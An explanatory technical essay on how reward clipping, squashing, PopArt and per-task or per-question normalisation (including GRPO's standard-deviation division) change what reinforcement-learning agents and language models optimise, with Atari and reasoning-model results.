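A reward for winning is easy for a learning algorithm to handle because it is always 1, 0 or −1. Points vary far more: one step of Pong changes the score by at most 1, while one step of Ms. Pac-Man can add 1,600. In most algorithms, larger returns produce larger updates, so a learning rate that suits Pong can ruin a network that is learning Ms. Pac-Man. Engineers have found several ways to bring the numbers into a common range, but some of them change the agent's goal and so can change which policy is best.

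### Multiplying rewards and shifting them

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, with or without a discount. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so an agent that receives 0.01 per point has the same best policy as one that receives 1 per point.

This holds as long as the agent maximises only reward. Many algorithms also add a bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of the agent's choices, so that it keeps exploring. If an engineer divides the rewards by 1,000 and leaves the bonus unchanged, the bonus counts for 1,000 times as much relative to reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which learns more than 150 tasks with the same settings. To keep the entropy bonus in proportion, DreamerV3 divides the returns in each task by the range between their 5th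 and 95th percentiles. It doesn't rescale returns when this range is below 1, because enlarging tiny returns would also enlarge the noise in them.

The scale of rewards can affect an agent's results even when the best policy stays the same. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained a simple agent on a row of nine positions and multiplied all its rewards by various constants. Its results got worse quickly once the constant was much smaller or much larger than 1.

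Adding the same number b to every reward is riskier, because it raises the total return of a T-step game by b × T. The Stag Hunt game of Adalat and colleagues always lasts 20 rounds, so adding 0.01 per round would give every policy an extra 0.2 and leave their ranking unchanged. In the maze, the three policies take different numbers of steps, so the same addition changes their ranking. The table shows the expected total return with a reward of 1 for a win and γ = 1.

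| Added at every step | A (300 steps) | B (50 steps) | C (600 steps) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.01 | 3.90 | 1.10 | 6.30 | C |
| −0.01 | −2.10 | 0.10 | −5.70 | B |

Adding a hundredth of the reward for a win to every step makes the slowest policy the best, and subtracting the same amount makes the fastest one the best. With a discount factor γ, adding a constant b to the reward at each step changes the return of a T-step episode by b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which still depends on T. The change is the same for every policy, b/(1 − γ), only if the task never ends.

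### What clipping counts

Reward clipping leaves rewards between −1 and 1 alone, turns anything larger into 1 and turns anything smaller than −1 into −1. The developers of DQN used it so that one learning rate would work for all their Atari games. In most of these games every reward other than 0 is at least 1 in size, and then, without a discount,

clipped return = number of gains − number of losses

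The agent is counting its rewards, where the game's score adds them up.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600 (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018, *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*). Suppose the agent has time to eat either five pellets or one 200-point ghost. The ghost is worth four times as many points, but after clipping, the agent receives a total reward of 5 for the pellets and 1 for the ghost. Even a 1,600-point ghost gives a clipped reward of 1, the same as a single pellet.

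*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives an even simpler example, a game of bowling with a single throw. With clipped rewards, any policy that always knocks down at least one pin is optimal, because one pin earns the same reward as ten.

Clipping can also make an agent underestimate large losses. An action that earns 1 point nine times in ten and loses 100 points the tenth time loses 9.1 points on average. Clipping reduces the 100-point loss to 1 point, so the action earns an average of 0.8 and the agent would keep taking it.

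Clipping can also undo a scoring system that favours winning. A large bonus for reaching the exit of the maze limits how much an agent will lower its chance of winning to collect coins, but clipping makes the exit worth the same as one coin.

Clipping does not affect Pong, whose rewards are already 1 and −1, or any game that rewards only the result. Some engineers keep only the sign of each reward, which is equivalent to clipping when points are whole numbers. Researchers still limit rewards this way. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trained its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reported their results in raw points.

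### Squashing rewards and squashing values

A gentler approach is to *squash* large numbers with a function that grows more and more slowly, so that a larger number still counts for more. What this does to the objective depends on whether the algorithm squashes each reward or the value it is learning to predict. Pohlen and colleagues used the function

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

which turns 12 into 2.7 and 100 into 10. They applied it to values. Their network predicts squashed values, and to form a learning target the algorithm first undoes the squashing:

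target = h(r + γ · h⁻¹(estimate for the next state))

The algorithm therefore adds the raw reward r to a value measured in points and squashes only the sum. The table compares one reward of 100 with five rewards of 12, without a discount.

| What the algorithm does | One reward of 100 | Five rewards of 12 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the points | 100 | 60 | One large |
| Clips each reward | 1 | 5 | Five small |
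| Squashes each reward | 10.0 | 13.6 | Five small |
| Squashes the value | 10.0 | 7.4 | One large |

Squashing each reward is a milder form of clipping and can reverse a preference in the same way. Squashing the value can't reverse a preference in a game without chance, because the squashing function h always rises with its input. Pohlen and colleagues prove that in such a game the network learns exactly h of the true values, and the best policy stays the same.

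The guarantee fails in games with chance, because the algorithm then averages numbers it has already squashed. An agent might have to choose between a sure 40 points and an even chance of 100 points or nothing. The gamble is worth 50 points on average, but its squashed value is half of 10, or 5.0, while the sure 40 has a squashed value of 5.8, so the agent takes the 40. For games with chance, Pohlen and colleagues could prove that learning converges only when γ is below about 0.02, and they trained with 0.999. This may matter little on Atari. The original console is deterministic, as Castro notes, although researchers usually add some randomness, such as a random wait at the start.

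DreamerV3 avoids the problem in a different way. Its squashing function, symlog, is sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 100 into 4.6. If the network learned the average symlog of the return, it would value the even chance of 100 points at 2.3, which converts back to only 9 points. Instead, the network spreads probability over a fixed row of possible returns, which lie close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. Its prediction is the probability-weighted average of these returns in their original units, which correctly gives 50 for the gamble. DreamerV3 therefore compresses the network's scale for returns, but the agent still maximises the expected discounted sum of raw rewards, with γ = 0.997.

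*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) applies DreamerV3's symlog to PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five. One version predicts the symlog of the return directly, so its value estimates could be too low where returns vary by chance.

### How PopArt works

van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt so that an Atari agent could learn from unclipped points. It keeps track of how large the learning targets have recently been, and the network learns to predict them on a standard scale.

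The last layer of a value network is a weighted sum. With a single input h to that layer, a weight W and a constant b, the network's output on the standard scale is W·h + b. PopArt stores a mean μ and a scale σ separately, and the value in points is

value = σ · (W·h + b) + μ

Each new learning target Y, the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, goes through three steps.

1. Update the mean and the scale. A small number β, such as 0.0001, sets how quickly they change, and ν is a running average of the squared targets:

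   μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY

   ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY²

   σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²)

2. Correct the last layer, so that this update does not alter any prediction:

   W_new = (σ/σ_new) · W

   b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

3. Convert the target to the standard scale, (Y − μ_new)/σ_new, and adjust the network towards it in the ordinary way.

Suppose W = 2, b = 1 and h = 3, with a mean of 0 and a scale of 1. The value is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The targets then grow until the mean is 50 and the scale is 10. The correction makes W = 2/10 = 0.2 and b = (1 + 0 − 50)/10 = −4.9. The output is then 0.2 × 3 − 4.9 = −4.3 on the standard scale, which is 10 × (−4.3) + 50 = 7 in points, as before. Without the correction, the old W and b would have given 10 × 7 + 50 = 120. Every other prediction would also have jumped, including those already accurate.

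If the target for this state is 80 points, it becomes (80 − 50)/10 = 3 on the standard scale. The network's error is then 7.3 instead of 73.

PopArt updates the mean and scale before it updates the network, which limits the damage from a sudden large target. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalised target is never further from zero than √((1 − β)/β), however many points it represents. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100.

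They tested the correction on a small prediction task rather than a game. A network had to read binary numbers below 1,024, but once in every thousand examples the number was 65,535. Ordinary training needed small steps to stay stable when the large number appeared, so the network learned the smaller numbers slowly. Rescaling without the correction allowed larger steps, but whenever the large number appeared, it made the network's predictions for the smaller numbers worse. PopArt, which includes the correction, avoided both problems.

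PopArt does not alter the reward. The target Y contains the raw reward, and PopArt adds back the mean it subtracted before the algorithm uses the value, so the subtraction does not act as a penalty or bonus for each step. Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that PopArt gives the same predictions as an ordinary network in which the updates to all layers but the last are divided by σ². PopArt therefore changes the size of the learning steps but not what counts as a correct prediction.

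An agent with PopArt and clipped rewards would still count its rewards. An agent with PopArt and raw rewards adds them up, because the engineer has removed the clipping. PopArt's contribution is to make that removal practical. (When one network learns many games at once, the rescaling also affects how much each game counts.)

### Fifty-seven Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained three versions of Double DQN, an improved DQN, on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. The first was the standard agent, which clips both the rewards and the errors (the gaps between its value estimates and their targets). The second and third clipped neither, and the third also used PopArt.

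"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" first measured the gradients, the raw adjustments that the algorithm computes for the network. It took the median gradient size over training for each game, then measured how much these medians varied across 95% of the games.

| Version | Largest typical gradient compared with the smallest |
|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor PopArt | More than 1,000,000 times |
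| Clipping | Almost 10,000 times |
| PopArt | About 20 times |

With a range of a million, any one learning rate is far too high for some games or far too low for others. PopArt controlled the range better than clipping did, because clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards come, which can still differ greatly between games.

The effect on scores was much less uniform. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games. On the human-normalised scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is a games tester, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference +34%.

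The median is the better guide. Applying the paper's formula to the raw scores in its appendix reproduces the median but not the mean. In Video Pinball the tester scored only 1,411 points more than random play, so the PopArt agent's shortfall of about 254,000 points counts as roughly −18,000%. That one game pulls the mean for all 57 games below −200%, and without it the mean is about +60%. Van Hasselt and colleagues presumably handled such extreme cases differently, but a mean that depends this much on one game is weak evidence either way.

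A median difference near zero might suggest that clipping hardly matters. The scores for single games show otherwise:

| Game | Random play | Games tester | Clipped | Unclipped with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
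| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

Scores in Pong, where clipping does nothing, were almost the same. The Bowling score improved by half, as the one-throw example would suggest. In Star Gunner, Chopper Command and Wizard of Wor, the PopArt agent scored less than random play. A change of objective is unlikely to explain results that bad, since an agent that pursued points with any success, even short-sightedly, should beat one that presses buttons at random. The agent probably failed to learn in those three games.

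### Ghosts and motherships

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts like pellets. The PopArt agent learned to hunt them, and the score rose from 2,711 to 4,964, still well short of the tester's 6,952. This is fairly good evidence that clipping had been limiting the agent, because both the behaviour and the score changed as expected from the difference in rewards.

Time Pilot is a shooting game in which destroying a mothership earns many points and takes the player to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. The PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly and advance, which looks like better play, but it scored only 4,870 points, compared with 8,339 for the clipped agent.

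Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount. Both agents used γ = 0.99, so rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away hardly affected them. The clipped agent played more safely and earned more in the long run, but most of that advantage came so late that the discount made it negligible.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. One policy earns 10 points at every step for 1,000 steps. Another rushes ahead and earns 100 points at every fifth step, but survives for only 300 steps.

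| Measure | Steady | Rushing | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 10,000 | 6,000 | Steady |
| Discounted points, γ = 0.99 | 1,000 | about 1,900 | Rushing |
| Discounted points, γ = 0.999 | about 6,300 | about 5,200 | Steady |
| Discounted clipped rewards, γ = 0.99 | 100 | about 19 | Steady |

An agent trained on raw points with a short horizon would rush. Clipping makes the steady policy rank highest again, because that policy collects more rewards, though smaller ones. The clipped agent has the wrong reward and the wrong horizon, but the two errors cancel in this case, so correcting only the reward lowers the final score. An agent can therefore learn from the game's true points, pursue them competently, and still score lower than an agent that cannot tell 10 points from 100.

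This explanation is only a plausible guess for Time Pilot, because no agent in the experiment had a longer horizon. The PopArt agent may instead have played the later levels badly, which a longer horizon might not fix. A test would train agents with and without clipping at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, and check whether the longer horizon made the PopArt agent play more safely and score more. Van Hasselt and colleagues also removed reward clipping and error clipping together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The same is true of the gain in Ms. Pac-Man, although clipping errors alone would not make a ghost worth the same as a pellet.

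### Later comparisons on Atari

Pohlen and colleagues trained agents on raw rewards, with a longer horizon (γ = 0.999) and squashed values. Their agent with a larger network beat an average human player in 40 of 42 games. It scored 922,518 in Video Pinball, so learning from raw points need not lead to a result as poor as the PopArt agent's in that game. In Bowling it averaged 211, while the best human game it had learned from scored 149. But it differed from Double DQN in many other ways, including its use of human demonstrations. The 42 games did not include Time Pilot.

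They also tried PopArt in place of squashing, with everything else the same, and the results were significantly worse. They suspect the demonstrations were responsible, because large rewards appeared in the first batches of training data, before the running mean and scale had adjusted. PopArt limits the size of a target, but a target of 100 can still cause a damaging update when most are around 1.

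Hessel and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of clipping and PopArt. Their agent learned the 57 Atari games with PopArt, and they compared it with versions that used clipped or raw rewards instead, changing nothing else. They trained each version eight times per game. The agent with raw rewards did very badly. Clipping did best overall, with what the researchers call "a significant edge" over PopArt, but PopArt scored much higher in several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor policy.

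This result is also relevant to Time Pilot. The agents in this comparison adjusted their own discount factors during training, guided by the undiscounted return, instead of using a fixed γ of 0.99. In some games, their effective horizon grew to 1,000 steps or more. Clipping still kept its advantage, so a short horizon is unlikely to be the whole reason counting rewards works so well on Atari, though it could be the reason in particular games.

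Hessel and colleagues suggest that the number of rewards is itself a helpful guide. In many Atari games, an agent that scores often also stays alive and keeps clearing the screen. Frequent rewards of equal size may also be easier to learn from than rare large ones, and clipping changes how an agent explores and how much risk it takes. They did not test these explanations separately.

Dropping the discount did not solve the horizon problem either. A version of the agent that learned directly from undiscounted returns did very badly in most games, although in Bowling it outscored Rainbow and Ape-X, two of the strongest Atari agents of the time.

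They then moved two agents, without further tuning, to 28 simulated control tasks. One agent had PopArt and the rest of the self-adjusting parts, and the second had the usual Atari settings, including clipping. The self-adjusting agent did much better, but this is not evidence against clipping, because every reward in those tasks lies between 0 and 1, and clipping does not change such rewards.

### The limits of normalising

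PopArt should make the scale of the rewards irrelevant, and in Hessel and colleagues' nine-position test it did so over several orders of magnitude. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) found a limit when it trained an agent with PopArt on Catch, a simple game, with the rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Each version was run 12 times.

| Rewards multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|
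| 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 |

The best policy is the same in all three versions, so the failure at 0.001 is a failure to learn that policy. One possible cause is the minimum that programmers often set for σ to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. If the targets vary by less than that minimum, PopArt cannot scale them up enough. The experiment does not show whether this happened.

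*K-Score* (2026) points out another weakness of running averages. They work well only when the recent past is a good guide to the present, but an agent's rewards change as it improves. PopArt's correction preserves the old predictions when this happens, but the network still has to learn targets whose scale keeps changing. Hafner and colleagues chose a fixed function for DreamerV3 partly to avoid this. They also warn against dividing rewards by their standard deviation when rewards are rare, because the standard deviation is then close to zero and the division enormously magnifies every reward.

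### Clipping bonuses for progress

Engineers also clip the shaping rewards they add to guide an agent. Clipping can spoil potential-based shaping, whose bonuses cancel only if the agent loses exactly what it gained. Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 3 in three steps of 1, and then a single mistake takes the agent back to 0. Without a discount, the bonuses are 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. If the engineer clips them to the range −1 to 1, they become 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the agent earns 2 every time it repeats the cycle.

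*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the effect of clipping the shaping reward for language-model agents. The paper states that the clipped reward no longer carries the guarantee. In 57,600 attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation, the agents went round in a circle in 1.2% to 1.5% of cases, and the credit that clipping wrongly added was 1.1% to 1.4% of all positive credit. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added. The effect was therefore small for these agents, but the paper does not rule out that an agent could learn to exploit the clipping.

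Clipping matters little where few rewards reach the limits or where their exact size carries little information. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small language model learned to solve school mathematics problems from a reward that another network had inferred from worked solutions. The researchers tried no clipping and five clipping ranges, the narrowest being −1 to 1 and the widest −10 to 10. The model solved 52% to 58% of new problems on its first attempt, with no steady trend as the range widened. It solved 57% with −1 to 1, the range that DQN used, and 58% without clipping.

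## Normalising across many tasks: which ones come to count

When an agent learns a single game, dividing all its returns by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. When one network learns many games, each with its own divisor, the divisors determine how much each game counts in the agent's objective.

### How a divisor becomes a weight

Let J_i be the expected discounted return in game i, and ∇J_i the direction in which to change the network to raise it fastest. If the agent spends equal time on N games, its average policy-gradient update, ignoring the missing powers of γ, is

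∇J₁ + ∇J₂ + … + ∇J_N

This is the slope of the sum of the returns, so a game scored in thousands has far more influence than one scored in single points. The multi-task version of PopArt keeps a separate mean μ_i and scale σ_i for each game. Subtracting the mean does not change the average update, because the agent subtracts the same number whichever action it chose. Dividing by the scale gives

∇J₁/σ₁ + ∇J₂/σ₂ + … + ∇J_N/σ_N

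At any moment, this is the slope of a weighted sum in which game i has weight 1/σ_i. As the agent gets better at a game, its returns usually become larger and more varied, so σ_i rises and the weight falls. If σ_i grew in proportion to J_i, each term would be proportional to the slope of log J_i, and doubling the return would count equally in every game.

An agent that could play every game perfectly would have the same best policy under any positive weights. The weights matter when getting better at one game makes the agent worse at another, or uses training the other needs. For example, a network might be able either to specialise in a game scored in thousands, or to play it slightly worse and do much better at a game scored in single points.

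| Policy | Large game | Small game | Plain sum | Weighted sum, σ = 100 and 5 | Weighted sum, σ = 2,000 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10,000 | 2 | 10,002 | 100.4 | 5.4 |
| All-rounder | 9,000 | 18 | 9,018 | 93.6 | 8.1 |

The plain sum favours the specialist. So does the weighted sum early in training, when the agent still plays the large game badly and σ for that game is only 100. A point in the small game is then worth 20 points in the large one. Once σ for the large game reaches 2,000, a small-game point is worth 400, and the weighted sum favours the all-rounder. The preference switches when σ passes about 310, although the rules and rewards of both games stay the same.

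Clipping the rewards narrows these differences but doesn't remove them. At γ = 0.99, a game that gives a clipped reward of 1 at every step has a return of about 100, while one that gives the same reward once every 500 steps has an average return of about 0.2. As an agent improves at a game, it also collects rewards more often, which makes that game's updates larger.

### One agent for 57 games

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single network to play 57 Atari games. Its value function had a separate output for each game, but its policy had to recognise the game from the screen. They added PopArt to IMPALA, a system in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and one learner updates the network. They also trained agents on DmLab-30, which has 30 three-dimensional tasks that test skills such as navigation, memory and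 laser tag.

| Tasks | Measure | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | Median human-normalised score | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, raw rewards | Median human-normalised score | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DmLab-30, training levels | Mean score, capped at 100% per level | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DmLab-30, test levels | Mean score, capped at 100% per level | 58.4% | 72.8% |

The Atari scores in the table come from games with randomised starts. When the games began from positions that people had reached, the PopArt agent's median was 101.5% with clipping and 93.7% without. Plain IMPALA's medians were 28.5% and 1.0%, respectively. A median above 100% means the agent beat the human tester in at least 29 of the 57 games. According to Hessel and colleagues, no single agent had done this before.

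Giving each game its own value output also adds capacity to the network, so the researchers trained another agent with separate outputs but no normalisation. This agent did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, both with and without reward clipping, so the extra capacity does not explain the gain.

With raw rewards, plain IMPALA learned nothing in at least half the games. Games with large scores probably dominated its updates, but raw rewards also cause trouble when an agent learns only one game, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The results with clipped rewards are better evidence. In the single-game comparison described earlier, clipping alone did slightly better than PopArt. Here, adding PopArt to clipping nearly doubled the median, which suggests that a better balance between games accounts for much of the improvement.

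The weights varied widely between games and during training. Without clipping, the running mean of the returns rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training, so a point in those games eventually counted for a small fraction of what it had at the start.

Training also had a second objective, as FTW's did. The researchers ran 24 copies of each Atari agent and favoured those with the highest mean human-normalised score, with each game capped at 100%. This measure weights the games in its own way. The tester's lead over random play was about 9,900 points in Centipede and 35 in Pong, so below the cap, one Pong point counts as much as about 280 Centipede points. Points above the cap add nothing. The median reported at the end weights the games differently again.

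### Language models: every question is a task

Engineers use the same kind of division when they train language models to reason. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program marks each one 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean mark and divides by the group's standard deviation:

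(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Each question has its own mean and scale, as each game does in multi-task PopArt.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Without the division, the average update for the question is ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest. With the division, and a group large enough to measure the standard deviation accurately, it is

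∇p / √(p(1−p))

To find the objective, look for a function of p whose slope is 1/√(p(1−p)). The slope of 2·arcsin(√p) is

2 × 1/√(1−p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1−p))

GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over the questions, while an algorithm without the division maximises the average of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this result and places GRPO in a family of similar algorithms. The table also includes division by the group mean, which *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) calls MaxRL.

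| Divide by | Objective for each question | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 2·arcsin(√p) | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Mean | log p | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Variance | log(p/(1−p)) | 4 | 11 | 101 |

GRPO's weights are symmetrical, so a question the model gets right 99% of the time also has a weight of 10. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% adds 0.44 to the objective, more than the 0.30 from raising it from 50% to 65%.

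When a network lacks the capacity to improve on every question, these weights can lower the average success rate. Suppose half the questions are of medium difficulty (p = 0.5), half are hard (p = 0.01), and the network can improve on only one kind.

| Choice | Medium questions | Hard questions | Average success rate | Average of 2·arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve on medium questions | 0.65 | 0.01 | 33% | 1.04 |
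| Improve on hard questions | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30% | 1.11 |

GRPO's objective favours the hard questions, which lowers average success by three percentage points. A perfect maximiser of this objective can never have a higher average success rate than a perfect maximiser of p, and may have a lower one. An engineer might still accept a lower average, for example if people most need answers to the hard questions.

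If the network has enough capacity to answer every question correctly, the objectives no longer conflict, because p = 1 on every question is the best result under all four. Davis and Recht add that the practical effect of the objectives is hard to predict when there are many questions, and they see no reason to prefer any of them to plain p.

### What a group of eight can measure

The weight of 10 at p = 0.01 assumes a very large group, but engineers often use only 8 or 16 answers per question. If the answers are all wrong or all right, each result minus the mean is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. With eight answers and p = 0.01, this happens 92% of the time.

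Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the average update with a group of any size. Dividing it by the update that p alone would produce gives the effective weights for a group of eight:

| Success probability | Weight, very large group | Weight, group of eight | Groups of eight with no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 1% |
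| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.6 | 92% |

With eight answers per group, a question at p = 0.01 has only 1.4 times the weight of one at p = 0.5, not five times. A mixed group of eight has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, which occurs when one answer differs from the other seven, so the algorithm never multiplies a group's results by more than about 3. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured this multiplier in five training runs with groups of eight and found that it averaged 2.84 for the hardest questions and 2.43 for easy ones.

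A larger weight also doesn't mean a larger share of the training. ∇p tends to be small for hard questions because the model rarely answers them correctly. Bay and Yearick used a set of 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate how much of the total update would come from problems that a Llama model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation raised these problems' share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

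### Keep the division or drop it?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called the uneven weights a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also doesn't divide by the length of each answer, which had made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones. In their experiment, Dr. GRPO reached similar rewards and produced much shorter wrong answers. Removing the length division should shorten wrong answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of removing the standard deviation.

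Two other papers offer some support for dropping the division. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to express confidence in its answers scored 0.06 higher on average without the division. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that leaving out the standard deviation helped on easy mathematics problems, where nearly all the answers soon earned the same reward, but made little difference on hard ones. That test used the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions. Dividing every question in the batch by the same number changes the size of the step but not the questions' relative weights, so the result is evidence about stability rather than about GRPO's objective.

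The best case for keeping the division is that it speeds up learning. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that it adapts the step size to each question. When p is close to 0 or 1, the slope of p changes slowly, so the algorithm can take a larger step without overshooting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with and without the division. After 300 rounds, the version with it led by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but did not close. A 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems showed no clear difference.

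Their explanation assumes at first that an update for one question does not affect the others, which rules out competition between questions. In their own training runs, the updates for different questions interfered with one another more as training went on. They therefore propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that selects each question with a probability proportional to its standard deviation σ_i and still divides by σ_i. With n questions, the average update is

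Σ [σ_i/(σ₁ + … + σ_n)] × ∇p_i/σ_i = (∇p₁ + … + ∇p_n)/(σ₁ + … + σ_n)

The σ_i in the selection rule cancels the one in the division, so every question has the same weight again and the algorithm follows the average success rate. It still takes normalised steps on each question and spends little time on those it always gets right or wrong. On the largely solved problems, it did slightly better than the version without the division.

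Bay and Yearick also found that progress was faster with the division in a simulation of 6,000 problems. The hardest quarter reached a success rate of 99% with it and 88% without it. But each problem had its own parameter, so improving on one could not make another worse. The simulation therefore tests the speed of learning but doesn't show what happens when a model lacks the capacity to improve on every problem.

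Other comparisons found hardly any difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters in three ways: dividing by each question's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly, and the researchers adopted the batch version because it was marginally better. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 52.6% of test problems with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average lead of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs, and training lasted only 80 steps.

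Small differences are unsurprising when groups are small, because the weights are then much closer to equal than the large-group formula suggests. The weighting could matter more with larger groups, or with a network that has to give up some questions to learn others.

### Several rewards for one answer

Rewards, like tasks, need balancing when an engineer gives a model several for the same answer, such as one for correctness and another for using the right format. The usual method adds the rewards and then applies GRPO. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn music into programs, points out that the reward that varies most can then dominate, whatever balance the engineer intended.

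Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that adding rewards before normalising them also loses information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 on each of two rewards. GRPO converts totals of 0 and 1 to −0.71 and 0.71. It converts totals of 0 and 2 to the same numbers, although the better answer has now earned both rewards. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. A further normalisation over the whole batch keeps the size of the updates steady.

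The methods were tested on a task in which a model learned to call software tools. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for the right format was 0 or 1. Each figure is an average of five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
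| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division by the standard deviation, the model did not learn the format at all. This may be because the rewards have different ranges. If half the answers in a group have the right format and all are equally correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the format differences. If half the answers score 3 for correctness and half score −3, the standard deviation is 3, so dividing by it reduces the differences to a third. GRPO's division therefore gives format much more influence than it has in the raw sum. Dr. GRPO removes the division, which suits a single right-or-wrong reward, but when several rewards have different scales, the one with the largest scale can outweigh the others, as can happen among Atari games.

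GDPO also changes the objective. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, and ignoring the batch normalisation, it maximises the sum of 2·arcsin(√p) over the separate rewards, where p is the chance of earning each one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding the rewards before normalising gives the same training signal to any two answers with the same total, while normalising each reward separately generally does not. The paper counts this in favour of separate normalisation, but an engineer who wants the highest total should want equal totals to count equally. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

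Normalising also does not make an easy reward and a hard one equally influential. In another experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. With a larger model, cutting the weight of the length reward to three-quarters or half had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit, but cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect.

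Changing the reward worked better than changing its weight. When the larger model could earn the length reward only for correct answers, its accuracy with GDPO on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. The model could no longer earn the length reward with short wrong answers.
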